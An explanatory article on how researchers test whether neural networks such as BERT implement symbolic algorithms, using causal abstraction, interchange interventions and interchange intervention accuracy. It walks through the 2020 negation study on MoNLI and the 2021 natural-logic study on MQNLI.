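# What it means to say that a neural network partially implements a symbolic algorithm

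## What does it mean for a neural network to implement an algorithm?

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output through layers of simple numerical units. Each unit computes a number from the numbers in earlier layers, and training adjusts the weights in those calculations until the outputs are mostly right. A symbolic algorithm is a list of steps over quantities that have names and meanings, such as "add the first two numbers, then add the third". A network and an algorithm can give the same answer on every input but compute it differently. To say that the network implements the algorithm is to claim that some of the network's internal states play the same role in its computation as the intermediate quantities play in the algorithm.

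Philosophers asked this question about brains long before anyone could test it on software. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) recount in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that early answers required only a mapping from the states of a physical system to the states of a computation, under which the system's steps mirror the computation's. "Triviality arguments" convinced many philosophers that this was too lax, and David Chalmers added the requirement that the causal relations among the system's parts match the structure of the computation. Geiger and colleagues spell out that requirement with the theory of causal abstraction, which compares how two systems respond when someone intervenes on their parts. Researchers who study the internals of neural networks now use "implement" in much the same sense. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) informally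 say that a network "implements" an algorithm when the two behave similarly under interventions.

Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, and Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, tested whether versions of BERT, a widely used pretrained language network, implement a symbolic algorithm. They moved internal states from one run to another and checked whether the output changed as it would in the algorithm. Both studies reported a partial match.

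### Natural language inference

The networks in both studies performed a task called natural language inference. The input is a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and the output is a label for the relation between them. The label is "entailment" if the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is, and "neutral" if the premise doesn't determine whether the hypothesis is true. The 2021 study also used a third label, "contradiction". "The three children are not holding plants" entails "The three children are not holding flowers", because flowers are plants. If the sentences are swapped, the label is "neutral", because children who aren't holding flowers may still be holding another plant, such as a fern.

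Negation reverses the direction of such inferences. Dancing entails moving, so not moving entails not dancing. This suggests a short procedure: work out how the two differing words are related, check whether the sentences contain "not", and reverse the relation if they do. A network that gives the right labels may or may not compute the relation between the words as an intermediate step. Geiger and colleagues trained networks that correctly labeled negated sentences even when the word pairs had never appeared under negation in training. They still regarded this as weak evidence, because no formal relationship links success on such a test to any particular internal structure.

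### A network that adds three digits

The 2021 study introduces these concepts with an imaginary network that receives three digits, x, y and z, and outputs their sum. The hypothesis is that the network first computes x + y and then adds z.

To test this, one first writes the algorithm as a causal model, a set of variables with a rule for computing each variable from others. Here the inputs are x, y and z, the intermediate variables are S₁ = x + y and w = z, and the output is S₁ + w. On the input (1, 2, 3), the model gives S₁ = 3, w = 3 and an output of 6.

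An intervention replaces a variable's rule with a fixed value and leaves all the other rules in place. For example, setting S₁ to 9 while keeping the input at (1, 2, 3) changes the output to 9 + 3 = 12. A causal model therefore contains more information than a table of inputs and outputs, because it also specifies what would happen if an intermediate value were different.

A neural network is also a causal model, with its units as variables and its weighted sums as rules. Researchers can read and overwrite any of those units exactly, which neuroscientists cannot do with brains. But the state at some location in a network is typically a long list of numbers, and nothing in the list is marked "9", so it is unclear what it would mean to set the network's intermediate sum to 9.

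We first need an alignment, which is a hypothesis about which part of the network's internal state corresponds to which variable in the algorithm. Suppose that location L₁ in the adding network corresponds to S₁, and location L₂ to w. We then take the new value from another run of the same network. If L₁ holds the sum of the first two digits, the state that represents 9 is whatever appears at L₁ when the first two digits are 4 and 5.

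This operation is called an interchange intervention, or swap. It uses a base input, which the network is processing, and a source input, which supplies the replacement state. For example, the base might be (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 6). The experimenter runs the network on the source and records the state at L₁, then runs it on the base, overwrites the state at L₁ with the recorded one, and lets the computation finish. The same swap in the algorithm replaces 1 + 2 with 4 + 5 and keeps the base's third digit, so the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

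Other outputs would point to other mechanisms. If the network still outputs 6, its output did not depend on what changed at L₁. An output of 15 would be consistent with L₁ already holding the sum of all three source digits. An output of 9 would suggest that L₁ carries only one of the first two digits and that the other reaches the output by a different path. It would not show which digit L₁ carries, because 4 + 2 + 3 and 1 + 5 + 3 both equal 9. Another source, such as (4, 7, 6), would distinguish the two cases, giving 9 if L₁ carries the first digit and 11 if it carries the second. A single successful swap also proves little, and the criterion for implementation covers all swaps.

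### The exact criterion

Write C for the causal model, N for the network, a for the base input and a′ for the source. The hypothesis about L₁ holds exactly if

C(a, with S₁ taken from a′) = N(a, with L₁ taken from a′), for every a and every a′.

There are 1,000 possible inputs of three digits, so the equation has to hold for 1,000,000 ordered pairs. The order matters because the output should be 1 + 2 + 6 = 9 with (4, 5, 6) as base and (1, 2, 3) as source, but 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 if they are swapped. A corresponding equation has to hold for w and L₂.

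With two intermediate variables, one can also replace both at once, each from its own source, and the number of possible tests grows quickly. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with only 81 possible inputs. Swapping one variable gives 81², or 6,561, combinations of base and source. Swapping two variables from separate sources gives 81³, or 531,441.

When a network and an algorithm pass all such tests, the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network. The 2025 formulation requires an alignment between the two. The alignment sorts the network's units into non-overlapping groups, one for each variable of the algorithm, plus a leftover group that the algorithm ignores. It also translates the states of each variable's group into values of that variable, with at least one state for every value. The abstraction holds if intervening on the network,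 running it and then translating the result gives the same values as translating the intervention first and then running the algorithm.

Under this definition, many network states may stand for one value, provided they are interchangeable. In the adding network, the digits 4 and 5 may leave a different state at L₁ from the digits 3 and 6, but both states stand for 9, and swapping in either must have the same effect on the output. Geiger and colleagues give a small example in their philosophical paper. Two units receive a pair of binary inputs. One computes the first minus the second, the other computes the second minus the first, and each outputs 0 if its result is negative. When the inputs are equal, both units are at 0. When they differ, one unit is at 1 and the other at 0, and the order of the inputs determines which unit is at 1. An algorithm that only checks whether the inputs are equal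 treats those last two states as the same.

The network's wiring may also be far denser than the algorithm's. In a network where every unit connects to every unit of the next layer, L₁ will depend on z as well as on x and y, and its state may correlate with z. Geiger and colleagues point out in the 2021 paper that this does not count against the hypothesis as long as the information about z at L₁ makes no difference to the output. But if two inputs produce the same state at L₁ while the algorithm assigns them different sums, no translation exists, and that alignment fails.

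Some versions of the definition are stricter than others. Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern, who introduced constructive abstraction, required a translation for every possible state of a group of units, whereas the 2025 formulation also accepts translations that cover only some states. Sutter and colleagues note that the strict definition requires matching outputs under every compatible pair of interventions, including ones that no source input would produce. Like most experimental work, theirs uses the looser version, which takes replacement states from real runs.

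### Why reading out a value is weaker evidence

An older method of looking for S₁ inside a network takes less work. It records the states at some location over many inputs and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict x + y from them. If the probe succeeds, the location contains information about the sum, but the rest of the network may not use that information. The 2021 study demonstrates this with a network small enough to check by hand.

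The network has three hidden units, and its output is a weighted sum of their activations. Two of the three weights are zero. The table shows what happens when we apply the swap described above to one unit at a time.

| Hidden unit | What it computes | Value on base (1, 2, 3) | Value on source (4, 5, 6) | Weight in the output | Output after swapping this unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | x + y | 3 | 9 | 0 | 6 |
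| Second | x + y + z | 6 | 15 | 1 | 15 |
| Third | z | 3 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The second unit adds all three digits in one step, and the other two have no effect on the output. But the first unit equals x + y on every input, so a probe can read the sum from it without error, and can read z from the third unit just as accurately. A researcher who used only probes would find both intermediate quantities of the hypothesised algorithm in a network that always gives the right answer, and could easily conclude, wrongly, that the network adds the first two digits and then the third. Swapping the first unit leaves the answer at 6, where the algorithm requires 12. Swapping several hidden units together also fails to give 12, since the result is 15 if the second unit is among them and 6 if it is not.

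Probes are still useful for finding what information is present in a network and where. Geiger and colleagues used them this way in 2020, then turned to swaps because probes alone could not show what role the information played in the network's predictions. Swaps also have limits. Sutter and colleagues argue that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful account of a network.

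### Interchange intervention accuracy

The exact criterion gives a yes or a no. To describe networks that fall short of it, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, introduced interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA. It is a plain fraction:

IIA = (tested swaps on which network and algorithm give the same output) ÷ (all tested swaps).

If the test covers every pair of inputs and the fraction is 1, the exact criterion holds. Researchers usually test a random sample because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of inputs. Geiger and colleagues observe in the 2025 paper that ordinary accuracy is a special case of IIA. When the base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing, so IIA measures only how often the network and the algorithm agree.

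The two measures differ widely for the small adding network. Its ordinary accuracy is 100%. If we align S₁ with the first hidden unit, the swap never changes the output, so the network and the algorithm agree only when the first two digits of the source have the same sum as those of the base, which is true of 6.7% of all pairs. If we align S₁ with the second unit, they agree whenever the base and source share their third digit, which is true of 10% of pairs.

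High scores also need careful interpretation. The paper that introduced IIA illustrates it with a tiny network for logical "and", which should answer true only if both inputs are true. The network is right on all four possible inputs. Its two hidden units are aligned with the two inputs of the "and", which gives 16 ordered pairs for each unit and 32 swaps in total. The network and the algorithm disagree on six of these swaps, so the IIA is 81.25%.

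The match is weaker than it looks, because the network fails whenever the algorithm calls for a "true" put together from two different inputs. On 24 of the 32 swaps the correct answer is false, and the network gets all of these right. On the other eight the correct answer is true, and the network gets only two right, both of which use the same input as base and source, so the swap changes nothing. The network fails on the other six because of its weights. The first hidden unit responds mainly to the first input but slightly to the second, the second unit does the reverse, and the total passes the threshold only if both units receive these small extra contributions. Geiger and colleagues then trained the network on a single swap, using the algorithm's output as the correct answer. One update of the weights raised the IIA to 100% without changing the answers on the four ordinary inputs, which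 shows that two networks can behave identically even though only one meets the exact criterion.

IIA remains the usual score. *PLOT* (2026), which presents a method for locating an algorithm's variables inside a network, defines it as the same fraction of base and source pairs, and so does *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how a Llama language model adds. But *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) points out that an average over pairs hides where the failures are, because the same score could come from errors scattered over all inputs or from an algorithm that fits one kind of input perfectly and another kind hardly at all.

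### Why the authors wrote "partially"

A single failed swap among the million in the digit example is enough to refute exact implementation, and trained networks of any complexity nearly always produce some. Geiger and colleagues wrote in the paper on IIA that they rarely saw a perfect score in complex networks. The 2021 study of language inference gave two reasons not to expect one: training is approximate and variable, and even the study's best network mislabelled about 12% of the test set. Applied strictly, the criterion would not distinguish a network that follows the algorithm on most inputs from one that never does.

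The early studies qualified their claims. A 2020 study concluded that BERT "at least partially embeds" a theory of word relations and negation. A 2021 paper concluded that BERT "partially realizes" the structure of a larger algorithm, and the phrase "approximate causal structure" appears in its abstract. In both, the word "partially" was based on sets of inputs, found by a search, on which every swap at a chosen location gave the result the algorithm required. Later work introduced graded definitions of abstraction for neural networks, and methods that learn a rotation of the internal state before swapping, so they can look for variables in places the early searches could not reach.

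## What did the 2020 study of negation find, and why did it say "partially"?

The 2020 study used a dataset that one very short algorithm can solve completely. Monotonicity NLI, or MoNLI, contains 2,678 pairs of sentences that differ in a single word. Geiger and colleagues built it by hand from the training set of SNLI, a large general-purpose collection of inference examples. In each sentence they chose, they used WordNet, a database that links general words to more specific ones, to replace a noun with a more general word (a hypernym) or a more specific one (a hyponym). They discarded any result that sounded unnatural. Each replacement gave two examples, one with the original sentence as the premise and one with the roles reversed. Exactly one of the two is an entailment, so half of MoNLI is labeled "entailment" and half "neutral".

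In 1,202 of the examples, the word "not" governs the replaced noun, as in the sentences about children who aren't holding plants. The other 1,476 have no such negation. All the replacement words also occur in the SNLI training data, so a network trained on SNLI can't fail simply because the words are new to it. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) released files that list the two differing words for each example and their distance in WordNet.

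### The algorithm INFER

INFER is the authors' name for the short procedure outlined earlier, which reverses the relation between the two words if the sentences contain "not". It has one intermediate variable, *lexrel*, short for "lexical relation". Its value is "forward" if the premise's word is the more specific of the two, as with "pug" and "dog", and "reverse" if it is the more general, as with "tree" and "elm". INFER has three steps:

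1. Set *lexrel* to the relation between the two differing words.
2. If the example contains "not", return the opposite of *lexrel*.
3. Otherwise, return *lexrel* unchanged.

A result of "forward" means entailment, and "reverse" means neutral. INFER labels every MoNLI example correctly because it restates the procedure used to make the dataset.

A network could implement INFER perfectly and still capture only part of what "not" does in English, because step 2 checks only whether "not" is present and ignores which words it governs. *ScoNe* (2023), a benchmark by She, Potts and colleagues, tests whether networks account for which words "not" governs. It was hard for networks that had been fine-tuned, or trained further, on other datasets, even ones designed for negation, but a modest amount of fine-tuning on the benchmark itself was enough for success.

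### How well the networks did on negation

Geiger and colleagues first measured how well four networks handled MoNLI. CBOW ignores word order, BiLSTM reads sentences in both directions, ESIM compares words across the two sentences, and BERT is the pretrained network whose internals they later examined. The table gives their accuracy in percent, first after training on SNLI alone and then after fine-tuning on some of the negated examples.

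| Network | SNLI | MoNLI without "not" | MoNLI with "not" | SNLI, after fine-tuning | MoNLI with "not", after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBOW | 78.9 | 64.6 | 22.9 | 65.9 | 95.5 |
| BiLSTM | 81.6 | 73.2 | 37.9 | 74.6 | 93.5 |
| ESIM | 87.9 | 86.6 | 39.4 | 56.9 | 96.2 |
| BERT | 90.8 | 94.4 | 2.2 | 90.5 | 90.0 |

BERT scored 2.2% on negated examples. Guessing would give 50%, so the score is too low to be explained by BERT not having learned the words. If "not" had no effect on its output, BERT would get the negated examples wrong about as often as it got the others right, and would score about 6%. It behaved much like INFER without step 2.

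Geiger and colleagues traced the failure to the training data, since only 38 SNLI examples have negation in both sentences. Adding MNLI, a more varied collection with about 18,000 such examples, hardly changed the results, perhaps because few of those examples depend on this kind of inference.

The pattern has held up in larger networks of the same type. In *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, Tan and Blanco (2026) trained BERT-large and a related network, RoBERTa-large, on SNLI, and each scored 6.0% on MoNLI's negated test examples. When they fine-tuned such networks directly on the negation data, accuracy passed 99% on several test subsets. Two small Llama language models, given the task without any examples, scored 43.5% and 48.5%, close to guessing.

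For fine-tuning in the 2020 study, the authors split the negated examples so that none of the differing words in the training part appeared in the test part. A network that had merely memorized a label for each negated word pair would fail this test. All four networks passed, but BERT lost almost nothing on SNLI while the other three lost between 7 and 31 points, so the authors chose BERT for the internal experiments.

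Two further runs suggest that BERT's knowledge of word relations comes from pretraining. Pretrained BERT reached 96.7% on the negated test examples without SNLI training. Without pretraining or SNLI training, it reached only 62.3%. That is still above chance, which the researchers took as a sign that the dataset contains some statistical shortcuts.

### Where to look for *lexrel*

BERT splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in 12 successive layers. Geiger and colleagues call these layers rows. At each row, the network's state for each token is a vector, a long list of numbers. They searched for *lexrel* at only three tokens: the differing word in the premise, the differing word in the hypothesis, and a marker that BERT places at the start of every input. This gave them 36 candidate locations, one for each of the three tokens in each row.

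The researchers first tried probes, which ruled out few candidate locations. Probes could read *lexrel* accurately at every location except the opening marker in rows 1 and 2, and they could read the final answer almost everywhere.

An earlier preprint of the paper has a sharper comparison that is not in the published version. A probe for *lexrel* was 99% accurate at the hypothesis word in row 3 and 100% accurate at the same word in row 11. Swaps at row 3 produced the cliques described below, but swaps at row 11 produced no set of examples on which BERT followed INFER. One likely explanation is that BERT classifiers usually take their answer from the opening marker, so information at the hypothesis word in row 11 has few rows left in which to affect the answer.

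### One swap by hand

The paper illustrates the method with two simplified examples. The base has the premise "this not tree" and the hypothesis "this not elm". "Tree" is more general than "elm", so *lexrel* is "reverse". Because the example contains "not", INFER turns "reverse" into "forward" and the label is entailment. This is correct, since something that isn't a tree can't be an elm. The source has the premise "a pug runs" and the hypothesis "a dog runs". Its *lexrel* is "forward" and it has no "not", so the label is also entailment.

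Putting the source's *lexrel* into the base changes *lexrel* from "reverse" to "forward". INFER is still processing the base, which contains "not", so it returns "reverse", and the predicted label changes from entailment to neutral. To test BERT, we put the vector from the pug sentences into the chosen location in the run on the tree sentences. If that location plays the role of *lexrel*, BERT should predict "neutral".

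Both examples start with the label entailment. If the vector carried the source's final answer instead of the relation between its words, the output would stay at entailment. This swap therefore distinguishes between the two hypotheses, which many other swaps don't. For instance, if neither example contained "not", the relation and the final answer would always match, so both hypotheses would predict the same output.

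When the pug sentences are the base and the tree sentences are the source, *lexrel* becomes "reverse" and the base has no "not", so INFER again predicts a change from entailment to neutral. In general, the output should reverse if the two examples have different values of *lexrel* and stay the same otherwise.

### Seven million swaps and a search for cliques

Testing every ordered pair of examples at all 36 locations would have taken about 258 million swaps, more than the researchers could compute. Instead, they tested a random selection of pairs at each location and chose the location with the most promising results, which was the hypothesis word in row 3. They then tested every pair there, about 7 million swaps (2,678²).

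The researchers organized the results as a graph. Each example is a point, and a line joins two examples if the swaps in both directions give the output that INFER predicts. If BERT followed INFER at this location on all of MoNLI, every point would be joined to every other. If it did so only on some inputs, the graph might still contain cliques, which are sets of points that are all joined to each other. Within a clique, BERT and INFER agree on every swap of *lexrel*, so the exact criterion holds as long as both the base and the source come from that set.

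The authors needed one more condition, because a clique can be large even if replacing the contents of the chosen location never changes the output. In that case, all the "forward" examples that BERT labels correctly would form one clique, since INFER predicts no change for any swap among them. This clique would be very large, because MoNLI has 1,339 examples with each value of *lexrel*. The authors therefore looked only for cliques that contain at least one impactful swap, meaning one that should reverse the output. Such a clique necessarily includes examples of both relations.

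Finding the largest clique in a graph is computationally hard, so the researchers used a greedy search, which takes the best-looking step each time and never goes back. It starts with all the examples and repeatedly deletes the one with the fewest impactful links, until every remaining example has at least a set minimum number of them. It then repeatedly deletes the example with the fewest links of any kind until only a clique is left. The researchers tried minimums from 1 to 10 and kept the best results.

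The search found four separate cliques, with 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. The largest contains 3.7% of MoNLI's examples, and the four together contain 245, or 9.1%. The authors calculated that cliques of more than 20 examples would almost never occur if swapping made the output random.

The clique of 98 examples contains 9,604 ordered pairs, and BERT gave the predicted output on all of them. The difficulty of this test depends on the mix of relations. If the clique had 49 examples of each kind, 4,802 of the swaps should reverse the output, but if it had 97 of one kind and one of the other, only 194 should. Geiger and colleagues report "many" impactful pairs in each of the four cliques.

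The 98 word pairs in the largest clique also involve only 13 of the 69 hyponyms in MoNLI, whereas random samples of 98 examples consistently contained more than 30. The authors took this to mean that the clique "reflects a coherent semantic space". This narrow range also limits the result, because the match covers a small family of words while INFER is supposed to work for any pair. Other algorithms might also fit those 98 examples.

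More recent work on negation shows how a swapped state can pass some tests without carrying the variable it is supposed to. In *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026) studied two newer language models, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini, without fine-tuning them. The models read an assumption and a claim, and answered that the claim must be true, must be false or cannot be determined. One variable in the proposed algorithm records whether the two sentences have the same polarity, meaning that both affirm an event or both deny it. Doan and colleagues learned which part of the network's state to swap for that variable, and tested the swap on base inputs whose two sentences described the same event.

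When the source's sentences also described the same event, the swaps mostly had the expected effect. A source with the opposite relation reversed the answer more than 99% of the time, and one with the same relation left it unchanged in 85.5% to 98.4% of cases. When the source's sentences described different events, a source with the opposite relation still reversed the answer more than 99% of the time. But one with the same relation, which should have changed nothing, left the answer unchanged in at most 13.5% of cases. Almost any state from a source of this second kind reversed the answer, whatever relation it was supposed to carry, so a test that used only impactful swaps would have looked like a complete success.

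The 2020 clique test offers some protection against this mistake, because in a clique of 98 with both relations, many swaps must leave the output unchanged and others must reverse it. But this protection covers only sources inside the clique. Doan and colleagues found their failure using sources from a kind of input they had not used when learning the swap.

### From four cliques to "at least partially embeds"

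On four sets of examples, BERT's vectors at one location behave exactly as INFER requires *lexrel* to behave, and the sets are too large for random outputs to plausibly explain this. Geiger and colleagues concluded that BERT "at least partially embeds a theory of lexical entailment and negation". They made this claim at the "algorithmic level", the neuroscientist David Marr's term for the procedure a system uses to perform a task, as distinct from the task itself.

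The word "partially" is needed because the evidence covers 245 examples and not the other 2,433. An example outside the cliques may still pass many swaps, since failing with just one member of a clique is enough to keep it out.

The four cliques also can't be combined into one clique of 245 examples. If every swap between the 98 examples and the 63 had worked, the two groups would have formed a single clique of 161, but the search found no such clique. BERT's vectors for "forward" in one group may not work as "forward" in another. INFER has just one variable with two values, so every "forward" is interchangeable.

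The words "at least" are there because the authors thought that BERT might follow INFER on larger sets than they had found. They gave four reasons:

- They had tested every pair at only one of the 36 locations.
- BERT might store *lexrel* in different places for different inputs, whereas their search used the same place for all of them.
- They had swapped whole vectors, and the relation might occupy only some of the units in a vector.
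- A greedy search can miss the largest clique, and an exhaustive search is probably computationally impossible.

These are good reasons not to read 3.7% as the share of MoNLI on which BERT follows INFER. The figure measures what one search found at one location. But the limits of that search are not evidence that a larger set exists. A later reanalysis of MoNLI examined whether they explained the low figure.

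### How the claim changed between versions

The earlier preprint made a stronger claim, that the fine-tuned BERT "embeds modular, general theories" of lexical entailment. It defined a modular representation of the relation as one that plays the role of *lexrel* in INFER. It called the cliques "conclusive evidence" that BERT implements such a representation on several sizable subsets of MoNLI, and concluded that the study had found "a high degree of modularity".

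In the published version, Geiger and colleagues dropped "modular" and "general" from the main claim and put "partially" in the title. They write in the abstract that BERT's causal dynamics mirror those of the algorithm "on subsets of MoNLI", and that this "suggests" a partial embedding.

The swap results are the same in the preprint and the published version, including the location and the four cliques. The accuracy figures differ, with the analyzed network scoring 94.5% on the negated test set in the preprint and 90.0% in the published table. That difference can't explain the weaker wording, because the claim about BERT's internal structure is based on the swaps.

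"General" was the hardest word to defend, because a general theory of word relations would apply to all 69 hyponyms, not just 13. The authors had already reported that count in the preprint, where they wrote that it was "hard to say exactly what this tells us". In the published conclusion, they also admitted that their method was "not yet formally grounded". Geiger, Lu and colleagues set out to provide that grounding in 2021.

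## What did the 2021 study of quantified sentences add?

INFER has one intermediate variable with two possible values. In 2021, Geiger, Lu, Icard and Potts applied the same kind of test to an algorithm with 14 intermediate variables arranged in a tree. They used a dataset called Multiply Quantified Natural Language Inference (MQNLI), in which the difficulty comes from combining relations between words. For MoNLI, a network mainly had to have learned the relations themselves.

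### Sentences from a template

Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019), in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, generated MQNLI's sentences from a template with nine slots. The slots are, in order, a quantifier, an adjective and a noun for the subject, then "does not", an adverb and a verb, then a quantifier, an adjective and a noun for the object. The quantifiers are "every", "some", "no" and "not every", and each slot for a noun, verb, adjective or adverb has 100 possible words. The adjectives, the adverb and "does not" are optional. A placeholder fills any empty slot, so the premise and the hypothesis always line up word by word.

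Two words in the same slot are either identical or unrelated, so the task doesn't require knowledge such as that an elm is a tree. The network must determine what follows when one sentence has "rock" and the other has "large rock", one has "every" and the other has "some", and a negation applies to the result. The template allows more than 10²⁶ distinct sentence pairs. Nearly all of them are neutral, so the researchers sampled pairs to make entailment, contradiction and neutral equally common.

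The design leaves one shortcut. If a pair isn't neutral, a network can tell entailment from contradiction by counting the negative words ("no", "not every" and "does not") across both sentences. An even count means entailment and an odd one means contradiction. A network can therefore get this distinction right without combining anything, and the hard part is recognizing the neutral pairs.

### The algorithm as a tree

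The algorithm comes from natural logic, a way of drawing inferences directly from the words of a sentence without first translating it into formal notation. It uses seven relations, which Bill MacCartney and Christopher Manning had defined:

| Relation | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | couch, sofa | The two apply to the same things |
| Entailment | crow, bird | The first is more specific |
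| Reverse entailment | bird, crow | The first is more general |
| Negation | human, nonhuman | Everything is exactly one of the two |
| Alternation | cat, dog | Nothing is both, but some things are neither |
| Cover | animal, nonhuman | Everything is at least one of the two, and some things are both |
| Independence | hungry, hippo | None of the above |

The algorithm starts by comparing the words in each slot, then combines the results into relations between longer and longer phrases. One of the examples in the 2019 paper has the premise "every tall kid happily kicks every rock" and the hypothesis "no tall kid does not kick some large rock". The hypothesis is an awkward way of saying that every tall kid kicks at least one large rock. The main steps are:

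| Part of the sentence | Premise | Hypothesis | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject noun phrase | tall kid | tall kid | Equivalence |
| Adverb and verb | happily kicks | kicks | Entailment |
| Object noun phrase | rock | large rock | Reverse entailment |
| Verb phrase with object | happily kicks every rock | kicks some large rock | Entailment |
| Verb phrase with negation | happily kicks every rock | does not kick some large rock | Alternation |
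| Whole sentence | every tall kid happily kicks every rock | no tall kid does not kick some large rock | Entailment |

The fourth row follows from the two above it. Given MQNLI's assumption that large rocks exist, someone who happily kicks every rock also kicks some large rock. Adding "does not" to the hypothesis turns entailment into alternation, since nobody can both kick every rock and kick no large rock, though many people do neither. Finally, if every tall kid does the first of two incompatible things, no tall kid does the second, so the premise entails the hypothesis.

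The algorithm looks up each step in a table called a joint projectivity signature. For a pair of operators, such as "every" in the premise and "some" in the hypothesis, the table gives the relation between the resulting phrases for each possible relation between the input phrases. Each step therefore needs only the relations from the step below, not the particular words, so "rock" against "large rock" has the same effect as "tree" against "happy tree". If a network implements the algorithm's tree, it should be possible to swap one pair for the other without changing the result.

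### A test split built around the tree

Geiger and colleagues also used the tree to choose the network's training examples. They wanted a test that was hard but fair, meaning that the training data contained enough information to solve it. They judged fairness using a simple learner that is given the shape of the tree and the correct value at every node. It memorizes which output goes with which inputs at each node, then applies those local rules to new sentences. A training set is fair if this learner then labels every example correctly.

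For the hardest version of the task that was still fair, the researchers chose training examples that included every local rule applied to every possible input, but in as few combinations as they could. They used 500,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples. Four standard networks averaged between 47% and 54% on the test set, where guessing would give 33%. Two networks with the tree built into their architecture averaged 80.2% and 90.3%.

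In the 2021 study, BERT scored 88.5% without a built-in tree, and a BiLSTM scored 46.3%. The authors described BERT's score as state-of-the-art, although the better of the two tree-shaped networks had averaged slightly higher in 2019. The split favors a learner that combines relations step by step, so BERT's score makes it natural to hypothesize that BERT follows the tree to solve the task.

### BERT had been taught the intermediate relations

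BERT learned these relations from labeled subphrases as well as whole sentences. For example, the researchers trained it on the pair "rock" and "large rock" with the label "reverse entailment". When they left the subphrases out, its test accuracy fell from 88.5% to 54.5%, about the score of a 2019 network that didn't use word order.

This training was justified because the simple learner needs the value at every node, so by the 2019 standard the task is unfair to any network that doesn't get those values. In the 2019 experiments, each sentence pair came with 12 labels, one for the whole pair and 11 for the aligned words and phrases inside it. Without the 11 extra labels, every network failed the hardest version of the task.

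Because the researchers supplied the algorithm's intermediate values during training, a match with the tree would not be evidence that BERT arrives at natural logic by itself when it learns to label sentences. The swaps test only whether BERT uses those relations when it processes a whole sentence. Learning the right label for "rock" and "large rock" doesn't force a network to compute the relation between them inside a longer sentence, or to store it in one place.

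Later experiments on other tasks suggest that supplying intermediate values only sometimes gives a network the matching causal structure. In the paper that introduced interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), Geiger and colleagues trained networks to make an algorithm's intermediate values readable at chosen internal locations. In one task, the top-left of four handwritten digits indicated which of the other three to report. The extra training left IIA on the test set almost unchanged, at 20.5% compared with 20.6% without it. In the other task, following written commands in a grid world, the extra training raised the corresponding score from 44.3% to 68.4% on commands with new color combinations and from 35.6% to 45.8% on those with new size combinations.

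This training acted directly on the locations that the researchers later tested, whereas BERT's subphrase labels didn't specify any location. So it still made sense to test whether BERT used the relations it had learned.

### One node at a time

The authors didn't test the whole tree at once. For each node, they wrote a smaller algorithm with that node as its only intermediate variable. The version for the object noun phrase has two steps:

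1. Compute the relation between the two object noun phrases.
2. Compute the label from that relation and the rest of the sentence pair.

These two steps include all the other steps of the tree, so a network can pass the test for the object noun phrase however it processes the verb, the subject and the negation. The test also does not check whether the network computes the relation between "rock" and "large rock" by comparing adjectives and nouns separately, as the tree does. Passing such tests for several nodes does not show that the network connects those nodes as the tree requires.

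For each node, the researchers considered a restricted set of locations in BERT. They used 1,000 examples, which gave 1,000,000 ordered pairs to swap at each location. The 2020 study had tested every pair at only one location.

The 2021 study used only examples that the network labeled correctly. This makes failed swaps easier to interpret, because the network and the algorithm agree on every example before anything is swapped. But the results apply only to correctly labeled examples, which are most of the test set for BERT and less than half for the BiLSTM.

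The researchers then looked for cliques as they had in 2020, again with the weak requirement that each contain at least one impactful swap. They scored each node by the size of the largest such clique at any of its candidate locations.

### Swapping the relation between object noun phrases

We can use the object noun phrase to show what these swaps require of a network. For this phrase, the study examined a location in BERT's fourth layer. Suppose that the base has the premise "some kid kicks some large rock" and the hypothesis "some kid kicks some rock". The relation between the object noun phrases is entailment, and so is the final label. For the source, we can use the example about tall kids, which has "rock" in the premise and "large rock" in the hypothesis. Its object relation is reverse entailment, but its final label is also entailment.

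After the swap, the algorithm processes the base as if its premise had the more general object. Kicking some rock doesn't entail kicking some large rock, so the label should change to neutral. As with the pug and tree sentences, a location that carried only the source's final answer would fail this test.

When the roles are reversed, the tall kids are the base. The object relation then changes from reverse entailment to entailment, as if the premise were about large rocks and the hypothesis about rocks in general. But someone who kicks every large rock still kicks some rock, so the label should stay at entailment, and an inert location would pass.

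In MoNLI, a swap was impactful whenever the two examples had different values of *lexrel*, but in MQNLI the effect of a different value also depends on the rest of the base. In the tall-kid example, the answer stays the same if the object relation is equivalence, entailment or reverse entailment, and becomes neutral only if it is independence. That would happen if "rock" were paired with "tree", because kicking every rock implies nothing about kicking a tree.

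This makes the size of a clique harder to interpret. Two examples may be linked either because the location carries the right relation or because neither base is sensitive to the difference between their relations. A clique for the object noun phrase is better evidence if it includes many bases like the one about large rocks, where the quantifier "some" in both sentences makes the direction of the relation matter.

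### What the authors concluded

The authors concluded that BERT had some of the tree's causal structure and that the BiLSTM showed none. Their evidence for BERT was the cliques they found for each node among the 1,000 examples.

They described this result in several ways. In one version of the abstract, they wrote that BERT "successfully realizes the approximate causal structure" of the natural-logic algorithm. In the version listed with the NeurIPS publication, they wrote that BERT "successfully realizes parts of the natural logic model's causal structure". In the body of the paper, they wrote that BERT "partially realizes" that structure.

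These phrases mean different things. "The approximate causal structure" suggests that BERT follows the whole tree, with some errors. The experiment can't support that reading because it tested only one node at a time. "Parts of" the structure fits this design better, but it could suggest that BERT implements those parts on all inputs. "Partially realizes" is the safest of the three but also the vaguest, since it doesn't specify whether the missing part consists of nodes, inputs or both.

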